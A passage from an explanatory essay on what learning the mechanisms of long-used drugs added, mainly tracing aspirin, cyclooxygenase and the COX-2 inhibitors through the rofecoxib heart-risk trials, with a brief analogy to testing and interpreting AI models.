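# What later discovery of their mechanisms added to drugs already in use, from aspirin to lithium

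## How can a drug be in use when nobody knows how it works?

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of causes that links the molecule it acts on to the change in the patient. Drug companies today often start from a mechanism, picking a protein that plays a part in a disease and looking for a compound that blocks it. For most of the history of medicine, somebody first noticed that a substance helped, doctors began to give it, and an explanation followed decades later or not at all. Aspirin, the general anesthetics, the diabetes drug metformin, and lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, all entered medicine this way. Because doctors used these drugs for so long without an explanation, we can use their histories to ask what learning the mechanism added.

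Drugs like these four are common. Peter Imming, a pharmaceutical chemist at the Martin Luther University of Halle-Wittenberg, told The Scientist that if medicine threw out every drug without a known molecular mechanism, "we wouldn't be left with a lot". The magazine's other examples include acetaminophen (paracetamol), one of the most widely used painkillers in the world, and the wakefulness drug modafinil. On lithium it quotes the psychiatrist Scott Krakower: "We know enough to know how to use it." Doctors can know which patients benefit from a drug, how much to give them and what poisoning looks like without knowing what the drug does inside a cell.

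### Levels of explanation

A drug's effect can be explained at several levels, so "nobody knows how it works" is imprecise. The lowest level is the target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on to produce its effect. Next is the pathway, the series of chemical reactions or signals that changes when the target does. Above that are the tissue or organ and finally the symptom, which the patient notices. The explanation of aspirin's effect on pain is nearly complete across these levels. Aspirin blocks an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, so cells make less of a group of signaling chemicals called prostaglandins. Nerve endings in the inflamed tissue then become less sensitive, and the headache fades.

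For other drugs, only part of the mechanism is known. Biochemists can measure how lithium inhibits an enzyme called GSK3β, but nobody has shown that this inhibition steadies a patient's mood. The Scientist summarizes rival explanations, which involve the neurotransmitters glutamate and serotonin or the genes that control them. A biochemist who describes what lithium does to GSK3β and a psychiatrist who calls its mechanism unknown can therefore both be right, because one is describing its effect on an enzyme and the other its effect on mood. Researchers disagree even about the target of acetaminophen. Researchers in Germany found that it inhibits one form of cyclooxygenase, and another group proposed in 2011 that its breakdown products act on a receptor in the spinal cord, though later work disputes the second finding.

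Most drugs act on many molecules, so finding one of them is easier than showing that it accounts for the drug's effect. A target is well supported when the drug acts on it at the concentrations found in patients, and when interfering with the target changes the drug's effect. The most convincing evidence of the second kind is usually genetic. Researchers alter the protein in a mouse so that the drug can no longer act on it, then test whether the drug still works.

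The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a drug's label to summarize what is known of its action at "various levels (e.g., receptor, membrane, tissue, organ, whole body)", and to include a statement if the mechanism is not known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail in *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016). A drug that works in different ways in different diseases needs a separate summary for each, and manufacturers must leave out speculative mechanisms that nobody has tested.

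Imming thinks almost all good drugs have several molecular mechanisms, and that the more scientists learn about them, the harder it becomes to follow the "biochemical ripples" a drug sends through the body. If he is right, there may be no complete explanation for some drugs, and researchers can only ask how far up the levels the evidence reaches for each effect.

The four drugs differ a lot on this.

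| Drug | First medical use | First well-supported target | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1899, as a painkiller | Cyclooxygenase (1971) | Little about pain; more about whether other effects, such as those on cancer, run through the same enzyme |
| General anesthetics | 1846, ether in a public operation | The GABA-A receptor, a protein that quiets nerve cells (evidence grew from the 1980s to 2003) | Which targets matter for which anesthetic, and how acting on them removes consciousness |
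| Metformin | 1957, for diabetes | Complex I, an enzyme in the cell's energy supply (2000), and a contested one | Whether ordinary doses act there, and how much of the effect arises in the liver or the gut |
| Lithium | 1949, for mania | None; candidates include GSK3β and inositol monophosphatase | Nearly everything between the lithium ion and the patient's mood |

The years of first use are partly a matter of judgment. A surgeon in Georgia used ether in 1842 without publishing it, and nineteenth-century doctors gave lithium salts for gout. On any reasonable choice of dates, though, patients took aspirin for about seventy years before researchers identified its target, and metformin for about forty. Patients have taken lithium for more than seventy-five years, and researchers still haven't settled on its target.

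### What US approval requires

Drugs with unknown mechanisms could still reach the market because approval depends on other evidence. Ether and aspirin entered medicine when no US agency required proof of benefit. Congress added the requirement to demonstrate effectiveness much later, in 1962, according to FDA. Since then a company has had to supply "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The legal grounds on which the agency must refuse a drug include inadequate safety tests, a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness, poor manufacturing controls and misleading labels, but not ignorance of the drug's mechanism.

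FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) states that the purpose of a clinical study is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the illness passing by itself, the placebo effect, or an observer seeing what he hopes to see. Researchers usually do this with a randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment. They may compare the drug with a placebo, another dose, no treatment or an established drug. The regulation also allows a comparison with past patients in special circumstances, such as when the drug's effect is "self-evident", as with a general anesthetic.

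Lithium's label shows what evidence this standard produces when the mechanism is unknown. The current version from Hikma Pharmaceuticals (2022), one of the manufacturers, covers the mechanism in a single sentence: "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." It gives much more space to the evidence of benefit. In one trial, 81 patients aged 7 to 17 with mania or mixed episodes took lithium or a placebo for eight weeks. Their scores on a standard mania scale started at about 30 and fell by 12.9 points on lithium and 7.3 on placebo. The difference, 5.5 points after rounding, was modest, and its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.5 to 10.5. In a second phase, 31 young patients whom lithium had stabilized either stayed on it or switched to placebo, and those who stayed on lithium were much less likely to drop out. Both comparisons are evidence of benefit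 regardless of how lithium acts in the brain.

The label also describes what the body does to lithium, or its pharmacokinetics. The gut absorbs it completely, the body doesn't break it down, and the kidneys clear half of it in roughly 18 to 36 hours. This matters because lithium has a narrow therapeutic window, the range of doses or blood levels high enough to work but low enough not to poison. Toxic levels begin at about 1.5 milliequivalents per liter of blood, close to the levels that treat the illness, and above 3 a patient may progress to seizures, coma and permanent brain damage. Doctors manage the danger by measuring the level in the blood. They know enough about how lithium moves through the body to set a dose, even though they know very little about how it works.

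Regulators do consider a drug's mechanism when it is known. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that FDA issued for comment in June, says that a well-understood mechanism can reduce the trial evidence a company needs. A company seeking approval of a drug for an additional disease may be able to rely on one new trial plus its earlier trials in a closely related disease, and FDA judges how close the diseases are partly by whether the drug works in the same way in both. Evidence about the mechanism can sometimes back up a single trial, for instance where a disease comes from one faulty enzyme and the drug corrects that fault.

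Ignorance has a cost under the same draft. If nobody understands the disease or the drug well, the drug was less likely to work in the first place, and a single trial at the usual statistical threshold may let through too many false positives. The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the share of drugs entering such trials that really work, *α* the chance that a useless drug passes, and *w* the chance that a working drug passes. The share of passes that are false is then

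*α*(1 − *p*) / [*α*(1 − *p*) + *wp*].

If *α* is 2.5%, the common threshold, and *w* is 90%, about 3% of the passes are false when half the drugs work, and 20% are false when only one in ten works. Tightening *α* to 0.25% lowers that 20% to between 2% and 3%, but the trial then needs more patients to keep its 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. These inputs are only illustrative, but they suggest that knowing a drug's mechanism is worth roughly as much to a regulator as some extra trial evidence. A company that doesn't know the mechanism can still get its drug approved by providing that evidence.

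### Four possible gains, and a test for them

A drug can win approval and help patients before anyone knows how it works, but learning its mechanism could still improve treatment. The Scientist gives better drugs as the main practical reason to keep looking, since chemists who know the target can try to design compounds that act on it more selectively and so cause fewer side effects. Knowing the mechanism could also improve dosing. The FDA includes mechanism, along with pharmacokinetics, among the things a prescriber should consider, and says such knowledge can help in choosing a dose and tailoring treatment to the individual. An explanation might also point to a new use, if a second disease turns out to depend on the same pathway, or explain a hazard, so that doctors can tell which patients are at risk and which drug combinations to avoid before anyone is harmed.

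All four sound plausible, and somebody has claimed at least one of them for each of the drugs. But an improvement that followed an explanation didn't necessarily result from it. Doctors kept running trials and monitoring their patients, and would have learned some of the same things anyway. So we should credit an explanation with a gain only if trials, monitoring or chance would not have produced that gain without it.

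One warning on the lithium label concerns heart defects in babies exposed to the drug before birth. Early voluntary reports to birth registries suggested that these defects, particularly a rare one called Ebstein's anomaly, were more common after exposure in the first three months of pregnancy. Later studies compared exposed and unexposed pregnancies more carefully and indicated that any increase is probably small. Researchers raised the concern and later mostly eased it by counting cases, without relying on an explanation of how lithium works.

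The other warning is harder to judge. Common anti-inflammatory painkillers can raise lithium toward toxic levels because, according to Hikma Pharmaceuticals, they reduce blood flow through the kidneys, which then clear less lithium. A blood test would catch the rise even if nobody knew the reason. But a doctor who knows the reason can also be wary in advance of any other drug that slows clearance by the kidneys, including one that nobody has yet combined with lithium. The explanation is therefore useful, though perhaps not very useful while regular blood tests are in place. It also concerns how the kidneys handle lithium, so it would be just as useful if nobody ever learned how lithium affects mood.

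We can't observe how medicine would have developed if cyclooxygenase had stayed undiscovered, so the test relies on indirect evidence. We can check whether an improvement came before or after the explanation, whether the people who made it were working from the explanation, and whether drugs without an explanation improved in similar ways. Lithium is useful for the last comparison because there has never been an agreed mechanism for it. An explanation may also have only sped up an improvement. If trial and error would have reached the same result twenty years later, the explanation deserves credit only for saving those twenty years.

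### The same question about AI models

Developers of artificial intelligence are in a similar position. The models behind chatbots are networks of billions of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers during training to improve the model's output, and nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line. An intervention on an AI model is a change to its training, inputs or internal activity meant to change its behavior. A common one is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. Developers test an intervention much as doctors test a drug, by comparing how models behave with and without it, and they can often establish that it works long before anyone can explain why. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by what happens inside the model. It too might lead to a better method, a better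 choice of how much to apply, a new application or an early warning of harm. Since the time and money spent on interpretability could go to more tests instead, it matters here as well whether tests alone would have found the same thing.

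## Did finding aspirin's target lead to a better painkiller?

Aspirin was a modified version of an older drug, salicylic acid, which chemists had identified as the active ingredient of willow bark, a traditional fever remedy. After Hermann Kolbe synthesized salicylic acid in 1859, doctors prescribed it widely for rheumatism, but it had unpleasant side effects. According to Sinniah, Yazid and Flower's *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* (2021), the Bayer chemist Felix Hoffmann is said to have had a rheumatic father who urged him to find something gentler. Hoffmann attached an acetyl group to salicylic acid, and Bayer began selling the product as aspirin in the late 1890s. The paper describes aspirin as probably the first "me-too" drug, one that a company develops to compete with a drug already on sale.

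For the next seventy years chemists did not know how aspirin worked, so they looked for other compounds that eased pain, lowered fever and reduced swelling as it did. They found phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s. These are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), as are ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac. By 1971 trial and error had produced plenty of aspirin-like painkillers, but their main drawback remained that they damaged the stomach.

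### How researchers found the target

Nobody could explain how aspirin worked before prostaglandins were discovered. Ulf von Euler in Sweden and M. W. Goldblatt in Britain isolated the first ones from seminal fluid in 1935. According to *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a review of the drugs' heart risks, Swedish and Dutch scientists worked out how the body makes prostaglandins in the early 1960s. Until then, nobody could have asked whether aspirin interfered with that process.

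In an experiment on guinea pig and dog lungs, the lungs released a substance that made strips of rabbit aorta contract, and aspirin stopped the release. While going over this experiment, the British pharmacologist John Vane suspected that the substance was an intermediate step in making prostaglandins and reasoned that, if so, "aspirin might well be blocking the synthesis of prostaglandins". In 1971 he and his colleagues showed that aspirin, indomethacin and sodium salicylate all blocked this synthesis in preparations containing no whole cells and in a dog's spleen kept alive outside the body. Volunteers who took an ordinary dose of aspirin also had lower prostaglandin levels afterwards in their semen and in their platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot.

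The cell-free test suggested that the drugs acted directly on prostaglandin synthesis, and the experiment in volunteers showed that the effect occurred at doses people actually take. The evidence was stronger because three different compounds had the same effect. Prostaglandins contribute to pain, fever and inflammation but also protect the stomach lining, so this single action could explain both the drugs' benefits and their most common harm.

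Paracetamol relieves pain and fever as aspirin does, but it does little for inflammation, doesn't irritate the stomach, and inhibits cyclooxygenase only weakly. Researchers noticed that it inhibited crude enzyme from the brain more than enzyme from the spleen, and some guessed, correctly, that the enzyme came in more than one form. In 2002 researchers identified a form in dog tissue, COX-3, that paracetamol inhibits, but it may not exist as a working enzyme in people.

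In the mid-1970s Philip Majerus and his collaborators found that aspirin permanently attaches part of itself, an acetyl group, to the enzyme cyclooxygenase. As Rocca and Petrucci (2012) describe in *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*, Majerus's team made aspirin with a radioactive acetyl group, mixed it with proteins purified from human platelets, and looked for where the radioactivity went. Within minutes it had attached to one protein, cyclooxygenase, at aspirin concentrations too low to label common blood proteins such as albumin. Later work showed that the acetyl group attaches to a single serine, one of the amino acids that make up the protein.

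In 1995 Patrick Loll and colleagues published a crystal structure of the enzyme with aspirin's acetyl group attached. Cyclooxygenase has a long, greasy tunnel leading to its active site, and the serine carrying the acetyl group blocks it from inside. Drugs such as ibuprofen occupy the same tunnel but leave after some hours. This difference turned out to matter for aspirin's use in preventing heart attacks.

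Aspirin keeps arachidonic acid, a fatty acid stored in cell membranes, from entering cyclooxygenase. Normally, when a cell is injured or stimulated, another enzyme releases arachidonic acid from the membrane, and cyclooxygenase converts it in two steps into prostaglandin H2. This molecule is unstable, and other enzymes soon convert it into products that vary by tissue. Inflamed tissue makes a lot of prostaglandin E2, which sensitizes nerve endings. The stomach lining makes prostaglandin E2 and prostacyclin, which protect it from injury. Platelets make thromboxane, which *Aspirin* (Paez Espinosa, Murad and Khasawneh, 2011) describes as a potent activator of other platelets. The cells that line blood vessels make prostacyclin, which restrains platelets. Blocking cyclooxygenase reduces all of these products at once.

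On this account, a gentler aspirin looked impossible because the enzyme that made headaches worse also protected the stomach. For about twenty years, drug developers mainly used Vane's discovery to screen compounds, which chemists could now test against the enzyme in a tube before trying them on animals. This was quicker, but it tended to find more drugs of the same kind.

### A second enzyme and a hypothesis

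By 1990, several laboratories had results that were hard to explain with one enzyme. Around 1991, researchers identified a second, which they named COX-2, and the original became COX-1. Both catalyze the same reactions, but most tissues make COX-1 all the time, whereas cells mostly make COX-2 in response to inflammation. This suggested that COX-2 caused the pain, while COX-1 protected the stomach and helped platelets work. If so, a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain as well as the older drugs without harming the stomach.

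Researchers tested the idea in animals almost at once. *Selective inhibition of inducible cyclooxygenase 2 in vivo* (1994) compared indomethacin, which blocks both COX-1 and COX-2, with NS-398, an experimental compound that blocks mainly COX-2. Both drugs stopped the production of inflammatory prostaglandins in an inflamed pouch under the skin. Indomethacin also reduced prostaglandins in the stomach and caused lesions there, while NS-398 did neither.

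A safer painkiller was also needed. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites estimates that each year stomach and gut complications from NSAIDs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. Doctors using endoscopes found ulcers in 15 to 30 percent of regular users, though only 2 to 4 percent a year had a noticeable problem, such as bleeding.

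Chemists looking for a selective drug tested compounds against both enzymes. For each one they measured the IC50, the concentration that cuts an enzyme's activity by half, and compared the two:

selectivity for COX-2 = IC50 for COX-1 / IC50 for COX-2.

A ratio of 1 means the drug blocks both enzymes equally, and a high ratio means some doses will shut down COX-2 while leaving COX-1 mostly working. Crystal structures from the mid-1990s showed why such selective drugs are possible. The tunnel in COX-2 has a side pocket, and drugs such as celecoxib and rofecoxib have a bulky side chain that fits into it. In COX-1, larger amino acids close off the pocket.

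*Biological basis for the cardiovascular consequences of COX-2 inhibition* (Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald, 2006) reports that screening turned up selective compounds, and that the enzymes' crystal structures "subsequently explained" why this was possible. Developers needed to know that there were two enzymes in order to screen for selectivity, but they could probably have managed without the crystal structures.

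Celecoxib reached the US market at the start of 1999, and rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, followed a few months later. The studies behind the approvals mostly followed hundreds of people for less than six months and counted ulcers seen through an endoscope. Patients taking the new drugs had far fewer of these ulcers than those taking the old ones. The studies were much too small and short to rule out an increase in heart attacks.

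### The warning from volunteers

While companies were still developing the new COX-2 inhibitors, Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania was measuring their effects in healthy people. In *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* (1999), volunteers took ibuprofen or one of three doses of celecoxib. Ibuprofen cut the thromboxane in their clotted blood by 95 percent and celecoxib by about 7 percent, which was expected because platelets contain COX-1 and little or no COX-2. But both drugs also lowered the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in the urine. Until then, researchers had thought COX-1 was the source of prostacyclin in healthy blood vessels, partly because resting vessel cells in a dish contain only COX-1. The group concluded that COX-2 made much of the body's prostacyclin even in healthy people.

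FitzGerald's group suggested that blood flow was the missing factor, since other researchers had found that vessel cells switch on COX-2 when fluid flows over them. If so, a selective drug would reduce a substance that inhibits platelets but leave the one that activates them. The older NSAIDs reduced both. Rofecoxib gave a similar result in volunteers even though its structure is quite different from celecoxib's, so the effect seemed to come from blocking COX-2 rather than from a property of one particular drug.

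The dates are clear. The celecoxib paper appeared in January 1999, the month in which VIGOR, the largest trial of rofecoxib, enrolled its first patients, and almost two years before that trial's results were published. Grosser and his coauthors, who include FitzGerald, write that the measurements came before the first approvals and that the manufacturers did not follow them up with studies of the possible heart hazard. (FitzGerald has had research funding from Merck and Bayer and has consulted for several makers of these drugs.)

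In 1999 the group had a plausible route to harm but no estimate of how large the harm would be. Mice without a working prostacyclin receptor clotted more readily after an injury but did not form clots spontaneously. Other researchers replied that nitric oxide and the body's other restraints on platelets would make up for the lost prostacyclin, and it would take a trial to settle the question.

### What the large trials found

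VIGOR, the first large test of the COX-2 hypothesis in people, compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centers in 22 countries. The rofecoxib dose, 50 milligrams a day, was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use. The two drugs relieved symptoms equally well, and the gastrointestinal results supported the hypothesis. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction, compared with 121 on naproxen. The more dangerous of these events occurred in 16 patients on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen.

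Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues reported them in 0.4 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent on naproxen, and Grosser and colleagues use a fuller count of 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* gives the rate of serious clotting events of all kinds as 1.67 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.70 on naproxen. At the reported rates, 100 patients who took rofecoxib for a year instead of naproxen would have had 2.4 fewer stomach events, 0.8 of them dangerous, and about one more serious clotting event. Deaths from heart disease were equal in the two groups, at 0.2 percent.

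VIGOR had no placebo group, so these figures fit two explanations. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them as aspirin does, by stopping platelets from clumping. The trial's designers had considered the second possibility, and their methods section notes that patients on naproxen might have fewer clotting events because selective drugs don't affect platelets. For this reason, independent committees checked every heart event without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The published paper accordingly presents the difference as a reduction on naproxen. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents. With only 24 heart attacks in the trial, some of the difference could also have been chance.

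CLASS, the corresponding trial of celecoxib, gave the hypothesis less support. Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, in *The CLASS Study* (2000), enrolled 8,059 patients with osteoarthritis or rheumatoid arthritis in the United States and Canada. According to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)*, 7,968 patients took at least one dose, of whom 3,987 took celecoxib, 1,985 ibuprofen and 1,996 diclofenac. The celecoxib dose was two to four times the approved maximum. The published paper covered six months of treatment and suggested that celecoxib was easier on the stomach. Grosser and colleagues write that this advantage disappeared when the full data came out. Heart events also did not differ between the groups.

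About a fifth of the patients in CLASS were also taking aspirin, and defenders of celecoxib argued that aspirin's effect on the stomach had hidden celecoxib's benefit. They may be right, but aspirin could also have hidden a heart hazard. The comparison with diclofenac, which had been on sale since the 1970s, is more telling, because stomach and heart events were about equally common on the two drugs even among patients who took no aspirin.

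In the APPROVe trial, Merck tested whether rofecoxib would stop colon polyps from growing back. According to NEJM Clinician, 2,587 patients took either the drug, at the ordinary dose of 25 milligrams, or a placebo. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, a 2026 review, reports 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference this time. After these results, Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004.

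The difference in APPROVe became statistically significant only after 18 months. A trial with so few events may need that long to detect a steady excess, so the first 18 months were not necessarily safe. Two trials of valdecoxib, another selective drug, suggest that harm can come quickly in susceptible patients. They enrolled 462 and 1,636 people who had just had coronary bypass surgery, which strongly activates clotting, and treated them for 10 and 14 days. In the pooled results, heart attacks and strokes were about three times as common on the drug as on placebo.

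For celecoxib the best placebo comparison comes from six trials with 7,950 patients, which Solomon and colleagues pooled. The hazard ratio (the rate of heart and stroke events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) rose with the dose:

| Celecoxib dose | Hazard ratio against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mg once a day | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| 200 mg twice a day | 1.8 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
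| 400 mg twice a day | 3.1 | 1.5 to 6.1 |

The first two rows contain the same daily amount. A drug taken twice a day keeps COX-2 blocked for more of the day, so the prostacyclin account would predict the higher figure for divided doses, although the intervals overlap far too much to prove it. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a 2017 review, points out that 80 to 90 percent of patients on celecoxib were taking 200 milligrams once a day, which none of the six trials had tested.

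### How many people rofecoxib harmed

At the rates seen in APPROVe, a million patients taking rofecoxib for a year would have about 7,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Pharmacists filled tens of millions of prescriptions for the drug in the five years it was on sale. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

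Any figure like this multiplies a risk measured in a few trials by the number of users, so it is at least as uncertain as the trials. It also depends on how long people took the drug and how healthy their hearts were, and it can't show which patients the drug harmed. Still, the order of magnitude is believable. Many of these patients had little to gain from the drug, which direct advertising to patients had made a blockbuster although it suited only a minority. Grosser and colleagues quote an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of people taking the new drugs had been at high risk of serious stomach trouble from the old ones.

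### Do the older painkillers carry the same risk?

Defenders of the class replied, reasonably, that nobody had ever run a large placebo-controlled trial of the heart safety of ibuprofen, naproxen or diclofenac. If these older drugs also raised the risk, switching patients back to them would achieve nothing.

For diclofenac, the reply is probably right. In test-tube measurements, diclofenac, meloxicam, nabumetone and nimesulide are all about as selective for COX-2 as celecoxib. The MEDAL trials add to the evidence from CLASS. They compared diclofenac with etoricoxib, a newer selective drug, in arthritis patients. *Balancing the evidence*, a 2023 update on painkillers in rheumatic disease, reports no difference in clotting events between the two, though more patients stopped etoricoxib because of high blood pressure.

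Ibuprofen is a less obvious case because it blocks both enzymes, but Grosser and colleagues give a reason for suspicion. Platelets have so much spare capacity to make thromboxane that a drug has to block more than 95 percent of their COX-1 before they clump less. The effect of losing prostacyclin seems to grow more evenly as COX-2 activity falls. If ibuprofen is blocking 80 percent of both enzymes halfway between two doses, most of the prostacyclin that comes from COX-2 is gone while the platelets work almost normally, so for a few hours the drug resembles a selective COX-2 inhibitor. Any resulting hazard should be smaller than rofecoxib's and would take a larger trial to find. Ibuprofen may also affect the heart by raising blood pressure, which it did more than celecoxib in a substudy that *Exploring the Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Ibuprofen* (2025) describes.

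The largest direct comparison is PRECISION, a trial the FDA required as a condition of leaving celecoxib on the market. Nissen et al. (2016) assigned 24,081 arthritis patients with heart disease or a raised risk of it to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen, and followed them for almost three years on average. A heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease occurred in 188 patients on celecoxib (2.3 percent), 201 on naproxen (2.5 percent) and 218 on ibuprofen (2.7 percent). The results comfortably met the trial's goal of showing that celecoxib was not meaningfully worse than the other two drugs. Against naproxen, the hazard ratio was 0.93, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.13.

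Celecoxib was also easier on the stomach. In *NSAID choice*, Reed and Nissen (2019) report that serious stomach and gut events affected 1.1 percent of patients on celecoxib, 1.5 percent on naproxen and 1.6 percent on ibuprofen. This result is stronger than it looks because every patient also received esomeprazole, which suppresses stomach acid.

Reed and Nissen conclude that the clinical data do not support the idea that selective drugs are inherently bad for the heart. They also note that patients on celecoxib had the best heart results when they took no aspirin. If the prostacyclin account were right, aspirin should have helped, because it suppresses thromboxane. But this is weak evidence against the account, because the trial did not assign aspirin at random and patients who take it tend to have sicker hearts.

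PRECISION's broader conclusion goes too far. The average celecoxib dose was 209 milligrams a day, about half the lowest daily dose that the pooled trials had linked to harm. Most patients had osteoarthritis, and under the trial's rules their doctors could raise the dose of naproxen or ibuprofen but not of celecoxib. More than two-thirds of all patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to hide differences between drugs. There was no placebo group, so the results cannot show whether all three drugs are safe or all are slightly harmful. The trial does give good evidence that low-dose celecoxib is no worse for the heart than the common alternatives.

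The viewpoint *In Patients Experiencing Pain and Inflammation, the Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2026) goes further in defending these drugs. It argues that taking them is more often a sign of heart risk than a cause, since inflammation itself damages arteries. This is a fair objection to studies that compare users with non-users, but it can't explain the results of APPROVe or the bypass trials, which assigned patients to the drug at random.

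### How well the explanation of the heart risk has held up

Grosser and colleagues argue that the trials fit the prostacyclin account closely. If losing prostacyclin only strengthens the response to another trigger for clotting, harm should appear fastest in patients whose blood is already prone to clot. It appeared after days in bypass surgery patients, months in people with rheumatoid arthritis and more than a year in people with polyps. The harm occurred with three drugs of different structures, which points to their shared target as the cause. Grosser and colleagues also warn against picturing thromboxane and prostacyclin as two sides of a balance, because prostacyclin restrains platelets whatever has activated them. In mice, losing prostacyclin also raises blood pressure and speeds up hardening of the arteries.

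The list fits the results well, but the authors drew up most of it in 2006, when they already knew those results. The prediction made beforehand was only that selective drugs might cause clots. Researchers also still disagree about where the prostacyclin comes from. *LC-MS/MS Confirms That COX-1 Drives Vascular Prostacyclin* (2013) reports that COX-1 makes the prostacyclin in blood vessels after all, and that COX-2 is found mainly elsewhere in the body. Even FitzGerald's group accepts that nobody can say for certain which tissue produced a substance measured in urine. The warning from the volunteer studies may therefore have been correct but based on partly mistaken reasoning.

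### What the explanation deserves credit for

The new class of drugs relieved pain no better than the old one, as expected from the mechanism. If blocking COX-2 is what relieves pain, leaving COX-1 alone can't relieve any more of it. Some doctors believe that the selective drugs work uniquely well in certain patients, but Grosser and colleagues found only anecdotes to support this.

The improvement was in stomach safety, and the COX-2 hypothesis deserves a good part of the credit. Developers started from it, tested compounds against the two COX enzymes, and got drugs that worked roughly as it predicted. In seventy years of copying aspirin, drugmakers had already made a selective drug by accident. Diclofenac, on the market long before anyone had heard of COX-2, is about as selective as celecoxib, and the two performed alike in CLASS. Deliberate design made it possible to produce a more selective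 drug, rofecoxib, which showed both the clearest benefit and the clearest harm.

Doctors could also protect the stomach by adding an acid-suppressing drug to an ordinary NSAID, which they could have thought of without knowing about cyclooxygenase. PRECISION suggests that, even with an acid suppressor, taking a selective drug instead of an ordinary NSAID helps about one more patient in 200 or 250. COX-2 also helps ulcers heal, so the roles of the two enzymes are less separate than first thought. That may be why selective drugs reduce the risk of ulcers without eliminating it.

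The heart hazard came from the same simplification. Companies relied on an explanation that assigned COX-2 to inflammation and little else, and that left out the enzyme's part in making prostacyclin. They could build a drug from this incomplete explanation, but they couldn't use it to predict what the drug would do to a patient over three years. Rofecoxib would not have existed without the explanation, so both the drug's harm and its benefit should be counted among the explanation's results.

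The value of the early warning is harder to judge. In principle, it pointed to a risk that ordinary monitoring would have missed. Heart attacks are common in people old enough to have arthritis, and studies based on doctors' reports and prescription databases are bad at detecting a rise of one or two percentage points in something common. Most such studies found no danger from rofecoxib at the ordinary dose. FitzGerald's measurements gave a specific reason to run a placebo-controlled heart trial in 1999, but nobody ran one. A trial about polyps revealed the danger five years later, and it would have found the same excess even if no one had measured prostacyclin.

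The explanation was more useful after the trials reported. It attributed the cardiovascular risk to blocking COX-2 rather than to the rofecoxib molecule, so regulators had reason to suspect every selective COX-2 inhibitor and to re-examine older drugs such as diclofenac, which doctors had prescribed for decades without concern. Researchers had not been able to determine from prescription databases alone whether the risk was specific to rofecoxib.

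Pfizer took valdecoxib off the market in 2005, and celecoxib is now the only selective drug of this group still sold in the United States. In response to the trials, the FDA put a boxed warning, its strongest kind, on both celecoxib and the older prescription NSAIDs. Under the labels, doctors are to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time and not to give the drugs around coronary bypass surgery. European regulators restricted the selective drugs more tightly and bar celecoxib for patients with established heart disease, but they at first left their advice on the older drugs unchanged. Grosser and colleagues objected that the American approach of putting one warning on every NSAID gives doctors no help in choosing between them. Within these limits, celecoxib is an ordinary option for arthritis, mainly for patients at risk of stomach problems but not heart problems. Reed and Nissen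 would go further and make it the first choice among NSAIDs for anyone who does not need aspirin.

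## Did the explanation change how aspirin itself is used?

Many people take aspirin every day to prevent heart attacks and strokes, usually at 75 to 100 milligrams, about a seventh of the dose for a headache. The discovery that aspirin permanently disables cyclooxygenase explains why so little is enough, and why one tablet a day works even though the drug leaves the blood within hours. But at least one doctor was giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks twenty years before anyone knew its target, so doctors might have arrived at much the same treatment without the discovery.

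### Why a single dose lasts for days

*Beyond COX-1* (Ornelas, Zacharias-Millward and colleagues, 2017) reports that aspirin has a half-life of 13 to 19 minutes in the blood. The body turns it into salicylic acid, which has a half-life of about two hours and barely affects the enzyme in platelets. A tablet taken at breakfast is almost entirely gone by evening.

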